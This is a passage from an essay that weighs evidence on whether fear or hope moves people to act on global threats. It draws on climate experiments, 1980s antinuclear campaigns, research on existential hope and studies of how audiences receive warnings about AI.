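The largest test on a global threat is *Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024). The researchers assigned 59,440 people in 63 countries to one of eleven short interventions or to a control group, which read a passage from *Great Expectations*. One intervention tried to produce negative emotions with "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change. Participants then rated their belief in climate change and their support for climate policies, and said whether they would share a fact about the climate on social media. Finally, they could have real trees planted by doing a dull task, searching pages of numbers for particular combinations of digits. The researchers paid for one tree per completed page, up to eight.

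The frightening message increased willingness to share by 12.1 per cent, more than any other intervention, and it worked even on people who didn't believe in climate change. But it also appeared to reduce the number of trees people planted. This looks like what the second premise predicts, since fear made people more willing to click but less willing to do anything that took effort.

Vlasceanu and colleagues consider whether vivid messages about the consequences of climate change made planting a few trees seem futile. But they also noticed that the interventions that reduced tree planting were the ones that took longest, so participants who had spent several minutes on one may have just wanted to finish the survey. When the researchers adjusted for time, some of the reductions remained, while five other interventions now seemed to increase planting. Fear alone is a less convincing explanation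 because one of the interventions that reduced planting asked people to write a letter to a member of a future generation, which is not an especially frightening task.

The effect on policy support is also evidence against demoralisation. The frightening message reduced support among people whose initial belief in climate change was low to moderate. People who doubt that the danger is real can't be demoralised by it, at least in the sense used here. They more likely resented the message or thought it was exaggerated.

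A follow-up with some of the same participants makes it easier to separate fear from impatience. In *Psychological interventions that decrease psychological distance or challenge system justification increase motivation* (Cutler, Contreras-Huerta and colleagues, 2025), 3,055 people in six countries repeatedly chose between resting and clicking boxes quickly to earn money for charity. Both options took ten seconds, so nobody could finish sooner by refusing to help. In half the rounds the money went to a charity that reduces carbon emissions, and in the other half it went to one that provides food.

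People who had seen the frightening message chose to work for the climate about 3 per cent more often, relative to the food charity, than the control group did. If the message had convinced them that effort was pointless, they should have chosen it less often. The effect did not appear in a second measure, which used a mathematical model to estimate how much effort reduced a donation's value to each person. Cutler and colleagues excluded anyone who missed more than a fifth of the rounds, about a third of those who reached the task. Anyone who stopped responding because the whole thing felt hopeless may have been among those excluded.

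People put in less effort after a frightening message in one large experiment, but slightly more in a smaller experiment with better control over time. Neither experiment asked people to do anything with others. Clicking boxes for a charity is also very different from joining a campaign, where someone who has lost heart has to decide every week whether to turn up.

### The nuclear campaigns

No experiment can reproduce the fear of annihilation at full strength, so the antinuclear campaigns of the 1980s may be the closest substitute. By 1984 Jane Wales, who ran Physicians for Social Responsibility, thought the time had passed for speeches like Caldicott's, which insiders called "bombing runs". Wales said they knew it when someone interrupted a speech to say, "We know all that, but what can we do?" The following year Sanford Gottlieb, who led a campaign on university campuses, warned that courses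 on nuclear war were leaving many students feeling more powerless and depressed.

Sandman and Valenti thought that campaigners had misunderstood their audience. Polls showed that people knew how serious the threat was, which Sandman and Valenti took as evidence that the public wasn't apathetic. But most adults reported little fear. Sandman and Valenti concluded that most people were numb in Lifton's sense, and that the effort of not feeling anything was using up the energy they needed to act. They wagered that a frightening speech would revive people who were already committed and startle the apathetic, but would push anyone already terrified or numb further into numbness.

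This is in a sense a two-audience argument, but it divides people by their current state rather than by a lasting motive. It also explains how the same speech could succeed at first and later fail. Thousands of activists said they had joined because of a Caldicott speech, and Sandman and Valenti allowed that many people might really have been apathetic around 1980. By 1985, after years of nuclear winter studies and films about the bomb, a speaker was much more likely to be telling people something they had already heard and were trying to forget.

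Numbness is very hard to test for. Someone who says she isn't afraid of nuclear war may be suppressing terror, or she may not be afraid. Sandman and Valenti inferred numbness when people knew about the danger and didn't act, but people fail to act on many things they know about. The woman who says she isn't afraid might be busy, or think that one more person at a rally won't affect the Kremlin. A speaker would want to respond differently in each case, and only the numb listener needs gentle handling.

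Sandman and Valenti prescribed anger, love, hope and action. Anger, which the two-audience argument leaves out, directs attention at the people responsible. A study of peace activists in the early 1960s had found that fear and anger were their most characteristic emotions. Love gives people someone to fight for. In a fallout-shelter experiment from the same period, strong threats to the listener's family were more persuasive than threats to the listener alone, so love may make fear more useful as well as easier to bear. Hope, in their account, included a credible plan. They thought that the campaign to freeze both superpowers' arsenals attracted millions in 1982 because it offered one, and that many left when they could no longer believe in the plan.

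Sandman and Valenti's most practical advice is about action. People who collect signatures had noticed that passers-by were more willing to read a leaflet after signing than before. Sandman and Valenti took this to mean that commitment often begins with something small, and that the reasons come later. They recommended first steps that are easy, public and likely to achieve something. A speaker who follows this advice can ask people to act while they still feel despair.

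The best evidence they cite is a 1983 survey by Tom Tyler and Kathleen McGraw. Antinuclear activists thought nuclear war was more likely than the general public did, and worried about it more. They were also more likely to believe that people could prevent it and that citizens' actions would make the difference. In the terms of the previous section, they had a high *p* (the chance of catastrophe if people do nothing) and a low *q* (the chance if enough people act). Their confidence may have come from joining the movement, but the most worried people in the survey were still the ones taking action, which is difficult to reconcile with the idea that fear in itself demoralises.

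Some physicians continued to defend fear. Robert Mtonga was co-president of International Physicians for the Prevention of Nuclear War, a federation of doctors' groups. His *In fear, latent hope* (2013) distinguishes rational fear, which leads to a proportionate response, from irrational fear, which leads to a useless or harmful one. He compares his organisation to a doctor who warns a man to change his diet before he develops diabetes. In his view, fear of this kind works "in the service of hope", and the plain facts about Hiroshima and Nagasaki are enough to produce it without sensationalism.

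The comparison fits Witte's model well, because the doctor prescribes a diet along with the warning. It is less apt for nuclear weapons, because no individual can get rid of them alone. Defining rational fear as the kind that leads to sensible action also doesn't help a speaker much in advance, because she can tell which kind she has caused only from what her audience does later. It isn't clear, for example, whether Caldicott's pellets were a plain statement of the size of the arsenals or the kind of drama that Mtonga wants to avoid.

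Campaigners have also had to deal with too little fear. *Nuclear fear and anxiety* (Wertsch, 2025) describes how the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, which publishes the Doomsday Clock, has tried to maintain a productive level of anxiety about nuclear weapons. That level depends mostly on events. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, traffic to a website that maps the effects of nuclear explosions rose to twenty times its normal level and repeatedly crashed the site, before interest fell again. Evidently, most people did not become numb or stay terrified. For campaigners, the main problem with this fear may be that it fades before anyone gives people something to do.

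The political scientist Jeffrey Knopf thinks that fear and hope together help to explain why no country has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. The usual explanations are deterrence, the weapons' lack of military usefulness, a taboo and luck. Knopf argues that all of these depend on leaders and officers who are afraid of nuclear war and also believe that they can avoid it. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, Vasily Arkhipov persuaded the commander of a Soviet submarine not to launch a nuclear torpedo. Arkhipov had good reason to be afraid, because he had served on another submarine where an accident exposed several of the crew to lethal radiation. He could also act on his fear by talking to the commander.

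Knopf's main example is a letter that Nikita Khrushchev sent to John F. Kennedy at the height of the same crisis. Khrushchev compared the two of them to men pulling on a rope with a knot in it. If they kept pulling, the knot would become too tight for anyone to untie, but it was not too late to stop. He described the danger and the way out in the same few sentences.

If the woman in the lecture hall loses hope, she does nothing, but a leader who thinks war is coming anyway may strike first. Fear can also go wrong when a frightened public demands more weapons or gives in to a threat. So there is a case for giving people with power some hope because it affects what they do, even if it doesn't change how many of them act.

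The claim is hard to check against history. Knopf finds both fear and hope in a crisis that ended well, but there is no crisis with fear and no hope that ended in nuclear war to compare it with. On how the public responds, he relies on research commissioned in 2021 by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an organisation that works to reduce nuclear dangers. It found that messages based only on fear left people feeling hopeless and did not motivate them to act. This supports the second premise fairly directly, but only against messages based on fear alone. He also calls the right amount of fear "healthy" and places it between too much and too little, which is true but doesn't help a speaker judge how much to use.

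### Pinker and Torres on fatalism

In an essay adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, the psychologist Steven Pinker argues that talk of doom can make the danger worse. False alarms can themselves be dangerous, as when fear of Iraqi weapons helped justify the 2003 invasion. People also have a limited capacity to worry, and exotic risks may leave them with too little for nuclear war and climate change. His greatest concern is fatalism. He asks, "If humanity is screwed, why sacrifice anything to reduce potential risks?" and says that people who think this way will enjoy themselves while they can.

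His evidence is a 2013 survey in four English-speaking countries. It asked whether people agreed that the world's future looked grim, so that "we have to focus on looking after ourselves and those we love". Among those who thought our way of life would probably end within a century, a majority agreed.

This is weaker evidence than it seems. Pinker doesn't say how many of the other respondents agreed, so we can't tell whether the pessimists were unusual. Even if they were, a person who already cares mostly about her own family may find it easy to believe that the rest of the world is finished. People can also agree with the statement and still act. Many of the activists Sandman and Valenti describe said they carried on for the people they loved.

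Émile Torres, a philosopher who writes about human extinction, replied to Pinker in *A Detailed Critique of One Section of Steven Pinker's Chapter "Existential Threats"*. Torres argues that fear can be crippling but can also be a great motivator. Torres started working on existential risks after realising how much humanity could lose and how new some of the risks are. Torres adds that researchers in the field have thought about despair more than Pinker suggests. Some have written about "existential hope", the idea that the future could be extremely good if we get through the dangerous period.

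Pinker repeats a suggestion by the journalist Gregg Easterbrook that Americans are less happy than their prosperity would justify because they fear that civilisation will collapse. Torres replies that, as far as anyone can tell, there is no empirical data to support this. That reply concerns only Easterbrook's suggestion, not the whole argument about fatalism. The 2013 survey does provide some evidence about fatalism, although it is weak, and Torres quotes it without disputing the figures.

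Torres's story has the same weakness as the testimonials for Caldicott: we hear mostly from people who became activists or scholars after a fright, not from those who gave up. The experiments are better evidence than the survey or the story because they compare people who saw a frightening message with similar people who didn't. They give little support to the idea that such messages make most people fatalistic.

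Pinker's later dispute with Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, is mainly useful for separating the question of how high *p* is from the question of what happens to people who hear that it is high. In a 2026 open letter, Alexander begins with Pinker's objection that intelligence is not a single quantity that can keep growing, and replies that each generation of AI models has been more capable than the last. That exchange is about the first question, and resolving it would not answer the second.

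Pinker does acknowledge danger, and calls climate change and nuclear war real and unsolved. He also points out that the world has already cut its nuclear arsenals by 85 per cent and dealt with atmospheric testing and the ozone hole. He presents this evidence of response efficacy straight after the threat, as Witte would recommend. Torres doesn't want people to wallow in gloom either. Pinker and Torres disagree sharply about which dangers are real, but much less about what to tell frightened people.

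### What remains of the premise

The second premise is too strong. Fear usually helps a little, at least with attitudes and intentions, and the most worried people in the 1983 survey were the activists. A narrower and more plausible claim is that a message about danger is likely to demoralise listeners who already accept the danger and don't hear a response they can believe in. The six studies, the research for the Nuclear Threat Initiative and the example of the man who interrupted the bombing run all support this claim, though none is strong evidence alone. The evidence doesn't show how many people in an ordinary audience are like this.

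The narrower claim doesn't help the two-audience argument much, because "danger dominates" can mean either that most of the talk is about danger or that danger is all the listener takes away. The first seems fairly harmless, and if Witte is right, forty frightening minutes may even make people more willing to act on a good final ten minutes. Only the second should demoralise anyone, and a speaker can often prevent it without playing down the danger by offering a response her audience will believe in. With extinction, that response is sometimes the hardest part of the talk to write.

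Researchers could test this directly by giving people who already worry about extinction the same warning, either alone or with a way to respond, and asking them a month later what they still believed and what they had done. The experiment with 1,200 Americans compared fear and hope in articles about AI, but it measured opinions rather than actions. To find people like the woman from the lecture hall, researchers would need to look for those who still rated the danger as high but had stopped coming to meetings.

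## Which kinds of hope lead to action

The word "hope" covers several states of mind, and some of them give people a reason not to act. Campaigners usually say that a listener who already accepts the danger needs hope, and she does seem to need a response she can believe in.

### What hope is

Philosophers usually start by defining hope as wanting something and believing that it is possible but not certain. A farmer can hope for rain when the forecast gives it a 5 per cent chance, but not when she is sure it will stay dry. The definition sets no minimum odds, so a pessimist can still hope for a good outcome.

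Many philosophers think this definition leaves something out. The woman in the lecture hall wants humanity to survive and thinks it might, so she counts as hoping, yet she has lost the will to act. Another listener might want the same thing just as much and agree with her about the odds, but keep looking for something to do. A campaigner wants to give people whatever keeps that second listener looking.

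In the early 1990s, the psychologist Charles Snyder defined a hopeful person as someone who has a goal, can think of ways to reach it (*pathways*), and believes that she can start on one of them and keep going (*agency*). His questionnaire asks people whether they can think of many ways out of a jam and whether they pursue their goals energetically. A talk on existential risk that ends by proposing a treaty on AI chips gives a listener a pathway. If she still thinks that nothing she does could bring the treaty closer, she lacks agency.

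Hope in this sense is very close to efficacy. Geiger, Dwyer and Swim (2023), in *Hopium or empowering hope*, note that some researchers would count the motivational parts of Snyder's account as efficacy and keep the word "hope" for something narrower. The choice of definition affects what the research can show, because if hope includes the belief that one can act, we would expect hopeful people to act more.

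Optimism is the expectation that things will go well. An optimist about AI thinks a catastrophe is unlikely, but someone who thinks one is probable can still hope to avoid it. Wishful thinking is the mistake of judging something more likely because you want it. A campaigner is thinking wishfully if she concludes that a treaty will pass because she can't bear the thought of it failing, and if it does pass, she will have been right only by luck.

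### Hope and climate engagement

Most of the research on hope and action concerns climate change. Geiger and colleagues pooled 46 studies from 38 articles. They counted people as engaged if they took action or intended to, supported climate policies, or looked for information. In the 39 studies that measured the correlation between hope and engagement, it averaged .18, which means hope accounted for about 3 per cent of the variation in engagement between people. The results varied so much that a new study could plausibly find a correlation anywhere from −.35 to .63. Much of the difference between studies came from what people were hopeful about.

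| What people felt hopeful about | Studies | Correlation with engagement |
|---|---|---|
| Actions they could take, alone or with others | 7 | .40 |
| A goal or a solution | 13 | .26 |
| A message they had just read or watched | 9 | .25 |
| Life in general | 3 | .20 |
| Climate change in general | 9 | .13 |
| Climate change being minor, or solving itself | 5 | −.40 |

The hope in the bottom row is much the same as the false hope in the American surveys. The result for climate change in general may be weak because the question was vague. Someone who has just joined a campaign and someone who expects nature to fix the problem can both say they feel hopeful about the climate. It made no clear difference whether researchers asked about hope as a feeling or as a way of thinking.

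Experiments gave much weaker results. The 33 ways researchers had tried to make people more hopeful raised engagement by an average of *d* = 0.08. A randomly chosen person from the hopeful group would score higher than one from the comparison group about 52 per cent of the time, compared with 58 per cent for the fear appeals in the 2015 review. These percentages are only roughly comparable because the two reviews cover different topics and outcomes.

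The most common hopeful message was that society could deal with climate change, with new policies, solar panels or marches as examples. Researchers tested it twelve times, and the average effect (0.05) was too small to distinguish from zero. Two messages about what readers could do themselves had a larger effect (0.18), though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Such a message might explain, for example, that a government agency is likely to take ordinary citizens' comments into account.

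The largest effect by far (0.49) came from two long experiences, a training programme for environmental educators and a simulation called World Climate. However, neither study had a control group. The researchers compared the same people before and after, and someone who signs up for a training programme may be getting more involved anyway.

The worst results came from three experiments with messages promising that conditions would stay as they are if people acted. These messages seemed to reduce engagement slightly (−0.19), again just short of significance. This is awkward for anyone who talks about extinction, because "with a treaty, we survive" is the same sort of promise. But the comparison groups had read about severe damage if nobody acted. As Geiger and colleagues point out, the difference may have arisen because the warning motivated people, not because the promise put them off. They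 also note that none of the three messages described an improvement, such as better public health, so these experiments can't show whether people would work harder for a better world than for the present one.

### Why hopeful people might act more

The correlations between hope and action don't show that making people hopeful would lead them to act, because hopeful people could be more active for at least two other reasons.

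Action may produce hope. Some of the climate marchers in the interviews had no hope until they arrived and saw the crowd. Geiger and colleagues found what they call weak evidence against this explanation. None of the purely correlational studies followed people over time, so they can't show whether hope or action came first.

Alternatively, hope and action may both result from something else, such as believing that one's efforts would help. Suppose that fifty people in a room of a hundred believe this. Of these fifty, forty are hopeful and thirty act, and the hopeful ones are no more likely to act than the rest. Of the other fifty, ten are hopeful and five act, again regardless of hope. Altogether, twenty-five of the fifty hopeful people act, but only ten of the fifty who aren't hopeful, so hope looks like a powerful motive even though it has no effect in this example. A speaker who made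 everyone more hopeful without changing anyone's mind about whether their efforts would help would not get more people to act.

In the example, belief in efficacy drives both hope and engagement, and some evidence suggests that this also happens in real life. Geiger and colleagues cite a paper in which the link between hope and engagement disappeared or reversed once the researchers accounted for efficacy.

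Interest in the subject could also explain some of the link between hope and action. Smith and Leiserowitz (2013), in *The Role of Emotion in Global Warming Policy Support and Opposition*, asked 1,001 Americans how strongly they felt each of ten emotions about global warming. Worry was the best predictor of support for climate policies, followed by hope and then interest. Fear and helplessness did not predict support once the other emotions were taken into account. Hope correlated with interest at .64, so people who called themselves hopeful were often just people who cared about the subject. Hope still predicted support after Smith and Leiserowitz controlled for interest, but a survey can't control for everything that engaged people have in common. The hopeful people were also more worried than average, which is further evidence against dividing an audience into hopeful and fearful listeners.

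The experiments don't settle whether hope itself increases engagement. The messages made people moderately more hopeful (*d* = 0.31). Multiplying this by the average correlation of .18 gives an expected effect on engagement of about 0.06, close to the 0.08 that the experiments found. So the effects may be small because it is hard to make people much more hopeful with a short message. But in that case, the messages that raised hope most should also have raised engagement most, and they did so only when the analysis included one extreme result from the training programme.

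The evidence therefore slightly favours efficacy, but little of it covers the people for whom hope may matter most. Twenty-one of the 24 experimental studies measured engagement straight after the message, and only one of the 46 studies looked at climate activists. Hope could still keep long-term campaigners involved, even if it has no immediate effect on newcomers.

### How good news leads to complacency

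In 2014 the world's carbon emissions did not grow, for the first time in 40 years. Many commentators thought the public was tired of gloom, so it seemed natural to share this news. In *A cautionary note about messages of hope*, Hornsey and Fielding (2016) tested the idea by having 431 people read an optimistic, pessimistic or neutral message about progress in cutting emissions.

Readers of the optimistic message saw climate change as less of a risk to themselves than readers of the pessimistic one did, and felt less distress about it. As a result, they were less motivated to help reduce it. Contrary to the prediction, news of progress did not strengthen readers' belief that such efforts work. In an earlier study of 574 people, Hornsey and Fielding had also found that negative emotions were much more strongly associated with motivation than hopeful ones were.

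The comparison with the pessimistic message doesn't show that good news makes people less willing to act than no news, because the bad news may have motivated its readers while the good news had no effect. One experiment is also too little reason to give up on hope. *Can You Picture It* (Troy, 2025) still describes the choice between threatening and more positive messages as actively debated.

The result makes sense if we compare *p*, the chance of catastrophe if people do nothing, with *q*, the chance if enough of them act. Suppose a listener puts *p* at 40 per cent and *q* at 20. News that things are already improving might lower her *p* to 25 without affecting her *q*. She is right to feel more hopeful, but it now seems to her that acting would reduce the risk by only 5 percentage points instead of 20.

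Other good news lowers *q*. Karl thought governments would cheat, so he believed a treaty would reduce the danger only from 40 per cent to 39. If he learns that inspectors could watch every factory that makes the chips, because there are so few, he might lower the 39 to 20. He also becomes more hopeful, but for him the value of acting rises from 1 percentage point to 20. Both listeners could give the same answer to a survey question about how hopeful they feel.

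### Existential hope

People who study existential risk have a term for the good things that might happen. Owen Cotton-Barratt and Toby Ord, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, introduced it while trying to define a catastrophe. They imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the world and leaves humanity only a slight chance of escaping. If people do later escape, it seems wrong to call the takeover a permanent loss of humanity's potential, but it is exactly the kind of event that the study of existential risk is supposed to help prevent.

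Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, therefore propose definitions based on expected value, which is the value of each possible future multiplied by its probability and added up:

- An *existential catastrophe* is an event that wipes out much of the future's expected value.
- An *existential eucatastrophe* is an event after which there is much more expected value than before.
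- *Existential hope* is the chance of an existential eucatastrophe.

Suppose humanity is certain of a free future worth 100, until a regime takes over and life under it is worth nothing. If the chance of escape is 5 per cent, the takeover reduces expected value from 100 to 5, which is a catastrophe. An escape brings it back to 100, which is a eucatastrophe. J. R. R. Tolkien coined the word for the sudden happy turn at the end of a fairy tale. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think at least one eucatastrophe has probably happened already, when life began on Earth.

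The worse someone thinks our chances are, the stronger the case for calling survival alone a eucatastrophe. If the chance of an AI catastrophe is 40 per cent, avoiding it raises the expected value of the future from 60 to 100. If the chance is 95 per cent, avoiding it raises that value from 5 to 100, which is much more clearly the kind of jump they have in mind. They say the same about getting past any "great filter", a barrier that life is unlikely to survive.

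Existential hope in this sense is a probability, and it doesn't require anyone to feel hopeful. When Cotton-Barratt proposed on the Effective Altruism Forum that people might work on increasing existential hope, one reader found the name confusing because it sounded like the opposite of existential despair. Cotton-Barratt replied that English has no word for the chance of a good thing. Another reader suggested automating all the work needed for a comfortable life. Cotton-Barratt wasn't sure that this would change the long-term value of the future much, since people would probably do it eventually anyway. Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, accepts that catastrophes have a natural inverse but asks how useful the idea is in practice.

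People have since used the term more loosely. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that supports work on new technologies, uses it to mean an outlook on the future that takes the possibility of positive change seriously. According to a forum post by Skoglund and elteerkers, who runs the institute's existential hope programme, its website lists safe fusion energy and cryopreservation as possible eucatastrophes. Cotton-Barratt and Ord seem to have intended a much higher standard.

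Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope* describes a podcast in which experts say what a positive future looks like to them, and a fellowship for seven young scientists and entrepreneurs a year. The institute has also offered $10,000 for a meme. In *Launching the $10,000 Existential Hope Meme Prize*, it complains that the common reference points for the future are things like *Black Mirror* and *1984*, and asks where to find equally compelling ones for clean energy or a world without infectious disease. A free course teaches *worldbuilding*, or inventing a detailed and consistent future world. Announcing the course, elte wrote that it would probably offer few new ideas to people already convinced of the risks from AI, but would be an accessible introduction for newcomers.

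In Snyder's terms, an attractive picture of 2045 gives people a goal but not yet pathways or agency. The Foresight Institute seems aware of this. Its *Existential Hope Worldbuilding*, an interview with runners-up in a contest to imagine 2045, says such scenarios should prompt people to ask what steps they can take now. How much action the programme produces probably depends on how often people find a specific answer to that question.

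### The case for positive visions of AI

Some people in AI safety think the field badly needs these visions, because it describes at length what could go wrong and much less often what it is working towards. Films about AI are mostly bleak, from *The Terminator* to *Ex Machina*, and so are recent books such as Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. In a Pew Research Center survey from spring 2025, 34 per cent of people were more concerned than excited about AI, and 16 per cent were more excited than concerned.

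This imbalance might be a good thing if fear of loss motivates people best. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory, published in 1979, includes *loss aversion*, the tendency for losing $20 to hurt more than winning $20 pleases. Advocates of positive visions doubt that this carries over to extinction. The original research used hypothetical gambles in which people knew the probabilities, the stakes were fairly small, and the outcome affected only the person choosing. With AI, nobody knows the probabilities, the decisions affect everyone, and the stakes are almost too large to imagine. Advocates therefore prefer evidence from climate and health campaigns, where they think messages of doom have led to guilt and denial. They also cite a 2012 meta-analysis that found people were more likely to give up smoking or take up exercise after hearing about the benefits than about the harms.

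Some advocates of hopeful stories would keep the warnings and add stories about cures for disease, cheaper food, a personal tutor for every child, and fewer animals suffering on farms. They hope these stories would win public support for safety rules, attract talented people to the field, and make it easier for countries to cooperate, because a shared dream can unite people in a way a threat does not. The Future of Life Institute's *Envisioning Positive Futures with Technology* makes a similar case, with *Star Trek* as its example of an optimistic story that shaped how people think about technology.

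The doubt about loss aversion is reasonable, but it applies to gains as well. If people can't grasp the end of civilisation well enough for the usual psychology to apply, they probably can't grasp a flourishing future of a million years either. The evidence from health has the same problem as Witte's model, since a smoker can get the benefits of quitting by herself. The experiments on fear appeals mostly don't support the claim that warnings backfire. In Pew's figures, another 42 per cent of people were equally excited and concerned, so a majority were at least as excited as concerned, and many of them have presumably heard about the benefits already.

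The better argument is that people who see only disaster ahead may conclude that nothing they do will matter, and a believable good future is at least evidence that there is something to work for. Anders Sandberg, who has spent much of his career studying existential risks, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that "you have to be optimistic about the future to want to save it". elteerkers and Skoglund note that several early thinkers about existential risk, including Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, were transhumanists, who believe that technology could greatly improve human beings. They take this as a sign that a grand view of the future can lead people to worry about losing it. But a few thinkers are a small sample, and they may have been unusual in other ways.

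### Whether visions make people want AI sooner

A listener who hears that AI will cure cancer may decide that companies should build it as fast as they can. Although elteerkers and Skoglund are sympathetic to positive visions, they worry that such visions could speed up AI development without proper care for safety, attract people who underestimate the difficulties, and make acting on the risks seem less urgent. But they also think hopeful language could reach technology enthusiasts who currently reject all talk of risk, and whose views matter because some of them build the systems. They want any such vision to stress safety, for example by putting protective technologies ahead of dangerous ones.

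Hope is most likely to turn people against delaying AI when they expect the benefits soon. About 60 million people die each year. Suppose that AI would prevent every one of those deaths, and that a treaty would delay it by ten years but cut the chance of catastrophe from 40 per cent to 20. About 600 million people would die during the delay, but the lower risk would save 1.6 billion lives on average, so the treaty would still be well worth having. But a listener with five years to live would have a 60 per cent chance of a cure if the companies went ahead now, and no chance if they waited. She could understand all of this and still want AI quickly. A speaker who talks instead about the next thousand years makes a ten-year delay seem trivial, but also gives this listener very little to look forward to.

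In the experiment with 1,200 Americans, the hope article produced the most support for regulation, so hope doesn't seem simply to make people want to go faster. But the fear article produced more support for a pause, so hope may be less effective when the aim is delay. The test is imperfect because the hope article didn't mainly promote the benefits.

Organisations can hold both hope and fear. The Future of Life Institute organised the 2023 open letter that called for a six-month pause, and it also runs contests for hopeful stories. Holding both doesn't always lead to calls for a pause, though. Amodei has written at length about the benefits and dangers of AI, and his company is one of those racing to build it.

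One way round the problem is to describe benefits that don't require the most dangerous systems. In 2025 the Foresight Institute published two scenarios called AI Pathways. Future of Life Institute's *How We Keep Humans in Control of AI (with Beatrice Erkers)* (2025) presents them as alternatives to the race towards AGI (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most of what people can). In the first scenario, companies build powerful tools that have little ability to act on their own but provide many of the benefits people expect from AGI. The second, d/acc, relies on decentralised and defensive technologies. The listener with five years to live can both want a cure and support a treaty against more dangerous systems if she believes the tools in the first scenario could find the cure in time.

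### Two hopeful sentences

Suppose the speaker in the lecture hall has time for one more sentence and wants it to be hopeful. He could say, "AI companies are getting better at safety every year, and soon the systems themselves will help solve the problem." Or he could say, "So few factories make these chips that governments could enforce a treaty, and our senator has promised to back one if two hundred of us come to her meeting on Thursday."

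The first sentence lowers *p* and leaves the work to companies and machines, so someone who believes it can reasonably stay home on Thursday. The second doesn't change *p*, but it gives a reason to think that *q* is lower than it seemed and describes what the woman could do about it. The choice of action matters too. According to an article from the British Psychological Society, twenty fossil fuel companies are linked to a third of greenhouse gas emissions, so people who only turn off their lights leave most of the problem untouched. Asking the audience to stop using chatbots would be the equivalent mistake here.

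Neither sentence comes from an experiment. Unlike the first, the second could leave the woman with less hope than she had before the talk if only forty people turn up on Thursday.

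## When warnings and hopeful visions sound unrealistic

The third premise of the two-audience argument is that a mostly hopeful message sounds unrealistic to listeners motivated by fear. The man in the lecture hall found the treaty proposal naive, so he seems to be the kind of listener the premise describes. But plenty of people also call the frightening part of such talks unrealistic. When two researchers at Anthropic warned in September 2026 that AI could kill everyone, one critic compared the warning to a science fiction film and another called it a sales pitch. A speaker can't answer the complaint that a message is unrealistic without knowing which part the listener doesn't believe.

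### Four things a listener can disbelieve

A listener may doubt the stated odds, the mechanism (how the outcome would come about), the remedy (what people are supposed to do) or the speaker's motives. The table gives a sentence a sceptic might say in each case.

| What the listener doubts | About a warning | About a hopeful vision |
|---|---|---|
| The odds | "Ten per cent is a number somebody made up." | "Nobody can know that this will probably turn out well." |
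| The mechanism | "How would a chatbot actually kill anyone?" | "How would a chatbot actually cure cancer?" |
| The remedy | "China will never stop, so why should we?" | "No government is going to ban petrol." |
| The motives | "He wants us to think his product is all-powerful." | "He would say that, because he's selling it." |

Doubts about the odds or the mechanism mostly affect *p*, the chance of catastrophe if people do nothing. Doubts about the remedy affect *q*, the chance of catastrophe if enough people act. Doubts about the speaker's motives can undermine everything the speaker says.

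Each doubt needs a different reply. An engineer might accept the mechanism and still think "10 per cent" is falsely precise. Describing another disaster to her would not help. Karl, who expected governments to cheat on a treaty, needed facts about chip factories. If a listener thinks the speaker is selling something, more facts from the same speaker may achieve little and would be better coming from someone else.

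### How readers argued with a bright future

In October 2022 Troy and colleagues tested hopeful visions of the climate on 382 American adults. They had registered their predictions in advance, which makes it harder to pick out flattering results afterwards. Each participant read one of four blog posts. "Our Dark Climate Future" described the world in 2040 if people failed to act together, with higher temperatures, more coastal flooding and more disease. "Our Bright Climate Future" described the same year if they succeeded, when burning fossil fuels could be illegal and animals and rivers could have legal protection. The third post put the dark text before the bright one, and the fourth, a control, was about washing hands.

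Troy and colleagues then measured *counterarguing*, which is how much readers mentally disagreed with a post. Participants rated four statements from 1 to 7, such as "I did not accept the points made in the blog post". The average was 3.57 for the bright post, 3.54 for the combined one, 3.09 for the dark one and 2.86 for handwashing. All four averages are below the scale's midpoint of 4, so the typical reader did not reject even the bright future.

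The bright post provoked more disagreement than handwashing did, but few people object to washing their hands. The comparison with the dark post matters more for the premise. Troy and colleagues had predicted that readers would argue more with the bright post than with the dark one, but the half-point gap could have been due to chance.

Before reading anything, participants had said how well they thought the government served its citizens on climate change, and whether people could deal with the problem together. Those with low or average faith in the government argued with the bright post more than with the handwashing post, while those with high faith did not. People with little faith in the government were also the most frightened by the dark post. They look very much like the listeners in the premise, because they take warnings seriously but resist hopeful messages. But the experiment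 distinguished them by their opinion of the government and didn't measure whether fear or hope usually motivates them.

People with less faith that society could act together argued with all three climate posts, including the dark one, so a speaker would not win them over by leaving out the hope. Participants' faith in collective action averaged 5.1 out of 7, so we can learn little from the experiment about people who have almost none.

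Readers who argued more were less willing to take climate action. But none of the climate posts clearly increased willingness to act overall. The bright post left readers only slightly more hopeful than the handwashing post did, and that difference could be due to chance. Compared with the dark post, the combined post frightened readers about as much and did not clearly make them more hopeful.

The four statements also don't show what readers disagreed with. A reader who objected to the ban on fossil fuels may have thought that governments would never pass it, or that they shouldn't. Troy and colleagues mention both possibilities. The second is opposition to the ban, but it can sound like disbelief because "that will never happen" is more polite than "I don't want that". A speaker who proposes a treaty on AI chips will probably hear similarly ambiguous objections from people who enjoy using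 AI.

### Warnings in front of an audience

Responses to Soares's talk at Harvard suggest that many people find a warning about extinction believable. Among the 89 people who answered both of Kestin and Soares's surveys, the median estimate of the danger rose from 50 to 70 per cent. The change was smaller than it sounds, because respondents chose from seven ranges and the median moved only from the 40–60 range to the next one up. Fifty-four of the 89 gave the same answer both times.

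On average, people who had heard a little about the subject raised their estimates by 12 points, those with moderate knowledge by 10, and those who had heard a great deal by 3, while the handful of self-described experts lowered theirs by 4. The groups started with similar estimates, so it's unlikely that well-informed people changed theirs less because they were already more worried.

Kestin and Soares suggest that experts may have gained more from the counterarguments. One was that language models learn from human writing, so they may be better able to interpret human values than earlier kinds of AI. This is a doubt about the mechanism, and a newcomer might not see why it matters.

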